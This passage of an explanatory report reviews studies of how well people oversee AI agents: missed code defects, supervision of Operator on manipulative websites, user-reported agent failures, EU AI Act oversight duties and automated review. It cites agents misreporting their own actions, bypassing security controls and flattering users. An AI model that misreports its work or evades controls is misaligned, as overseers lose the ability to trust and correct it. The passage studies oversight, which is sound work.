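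The passed checks were accurate but not sufficient to expose the defect. In 35 cases people produced evidence that did expose it. In five of these they didn't recognize what the evidence meant, and in four more they recognized the defect but failed to fix it. They fixed the defect in the other 26 cases, and fixed another two defects without a targeted test.

People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not differ reliably between success and failure, so a system can't yet use them to warn overseers that their attention has slipped.

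A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between (*p* = .046). Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with the share of defects fixed ranging from 8 to 75 percent, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds, a single success may be enough to restore an overseer's trust. This would be a faster version of the effect Bainbridge feared in people who watch a machine that rarely fails.

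The tasks were single functions with no real consequences, and one participant said he had checked less because the stakes felt low. In a real project people might be more careful, but they would also have far more code to read.

### Supervising an agent on a manipulative website

An agent can also go wrong on a website designed to mislead its visitors. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built mock shopping, social media and video sites, each with one of 16 manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight. They watched a recording of the agent, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with its actions.

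Supervised runs avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone for 10 of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. For the ticked box, 80 percent of supervised runs avoided it, compared with 33 percent of people working alone. Much of the improvement came from the agent. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator had avoided 11 of the designs and had stopped to ask the user at the other five. On those five, the supervised runs succeeded between 25 and 82 percent of the time. The lowest rate was for a site that made people think they had to register an account, which many accepted as normal.

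People supervising an agent were slightly less likely to notice a manipulative design than people working alone, but they often avoided it anyway by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This is a point in favor of supervision, since an operator who stops a machine in time doesn't have to know exactly what is wrong.

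But their attention narrowed to whatever the agent was doing. Some looked only at the product it had selected. Eight people described switching back and forth between the agent's text and its browser, often missing actions, and 13 had to guess why it made a choice. Only about 11 people saw each design in each condition, so the individual percentages are rough. Participants were also watching a recording, so unlike users of Magentic-UI, they couldn't take over and correct the agent.

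### Which failures do users find hard to notice?

In these experiments, the researchers chose the tasks and often the errors too. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) instead started from users' complaints. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't want. They sorted these failures into 23 types. About a tenth of the reported failures involved an agent misreporting its own actions. For example, one agent said it had updated 15 files, but its user later found that it had missed one.

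The team then showed 73 experienced users examples of these failures. Users tended to expect the types of failure they considered more serious to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control as both serious and hard to notice, whereas excessive flattery is obvious to anyone who reads the reply.

These ratings are opinions, and each type of failure had only 14 to 17 raters. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who only found it plausible. Experience may have taught them what to look for, but the difference may also arise because users can only report failures they noticed. Sarter and Woods had the same difficulty with pilots, who couldn't report gaps in their knowledge that they didn't know about.

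### What EU law asks of the display

The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the EU's AI Act, will require companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, "high-risk" covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. An agent that orders pizza would not normally count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants probably would.

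As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to understand what it can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override it or stop it in a safe state. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on December 2, 2027, for the listed high-risk uses and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. It also notes that a system on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design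 changes significantly afterwards.

A display can clearly meet some of these requirements. For example, an engineer can test whether a stop button works without involving an overseer. Spotting anomalies is harder, and much depends on what "enable" means. The programmers in the October study could read the code, test it and change it, and they knew that the checks were incomplete. In that sense they were able to find the defects, but most still got through. A good display could satisfy the law if it asks only that oversight be possible, but these studies suggest that a display alone won't be enough if "effectively" means that people usually catch serious errors.

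Besides the display, Article 14 also allows safeguards that the organization using the system puts in place. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* says Article 26 requires these organizations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

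A second person helps less than they would if the two people's misses were unrelated, because a defect that is hard for one person is usually hard for another. If two programmers each had a 39 percent chance of fixing a silent defect, and their misses were unrelated, at least one would succeed 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.61²). On the task where only 8 percent succeeded, two people would reach about 15 percent.

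### Could better checks, training or automated review help?

Designers could reply that these are early screens and that improved ones would work better. The results for the specification give this some support, and people who used it liked the list of assumptions because it showed choices they hadn't thought about. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest also showing which requirements the automatic checks did not test. One of their participants noticed unaided that the supplied example never mixed capital and lowercase letters, tried a mix, and found that the code failed.

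Mittal and colleagues want displays to include evidence that doesn't come from the agent's report, such as screenshots or a short replay. In the pizza order, a count taken directly from the cart would have shown two items. This is the same remedy as the switch on the valve stem at Beznau. It works for facts that a designer knows the overseer will need, but it wouldn't have revealed the assumption about residency unless someone had thought to display it. The new screen in the third study also used summaries written by people, whereas a real system would have to generate them and would sometimes get them wrong.

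Trained overseers seem to notice more errors. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so the advantage apparently came from programming skill rather than familiarity with the tool. Halfway through the study, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They had fixed 28 percent of the silent defects before this and 51 percent afterwards. They checked about as often as before but recognized more of the defects.

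Some of that improvement may come from practice with the study's setup, and no participant was trained in oversight. The study included only seven advanced programmers, and they still missed 6 of their 14 defects. Participants' confidence hardly changed after the feedback, so even the better overseers couldn't rely on their confidence.

Another option is to have a second AI system review the first. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest automated judges that track each requirement while the agent works. Such a reviewer can read every line of a log that a person would skim. But if it reads only the log, it will also count three items in the cart. Giving it the agent's written reasoning as well may not help, as the UK AI Security Institute's simulation showed.

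Automated review would also change the human overseer's job. Suppose an agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 tasks and the reviewer removes 40 of them. The overseer then gets 960 results with 10 errors, probably the least obvious ones. The programmers missed most silent defects even though one appeared in every third task. The overseer would encounter an error in only one of every 96 results.
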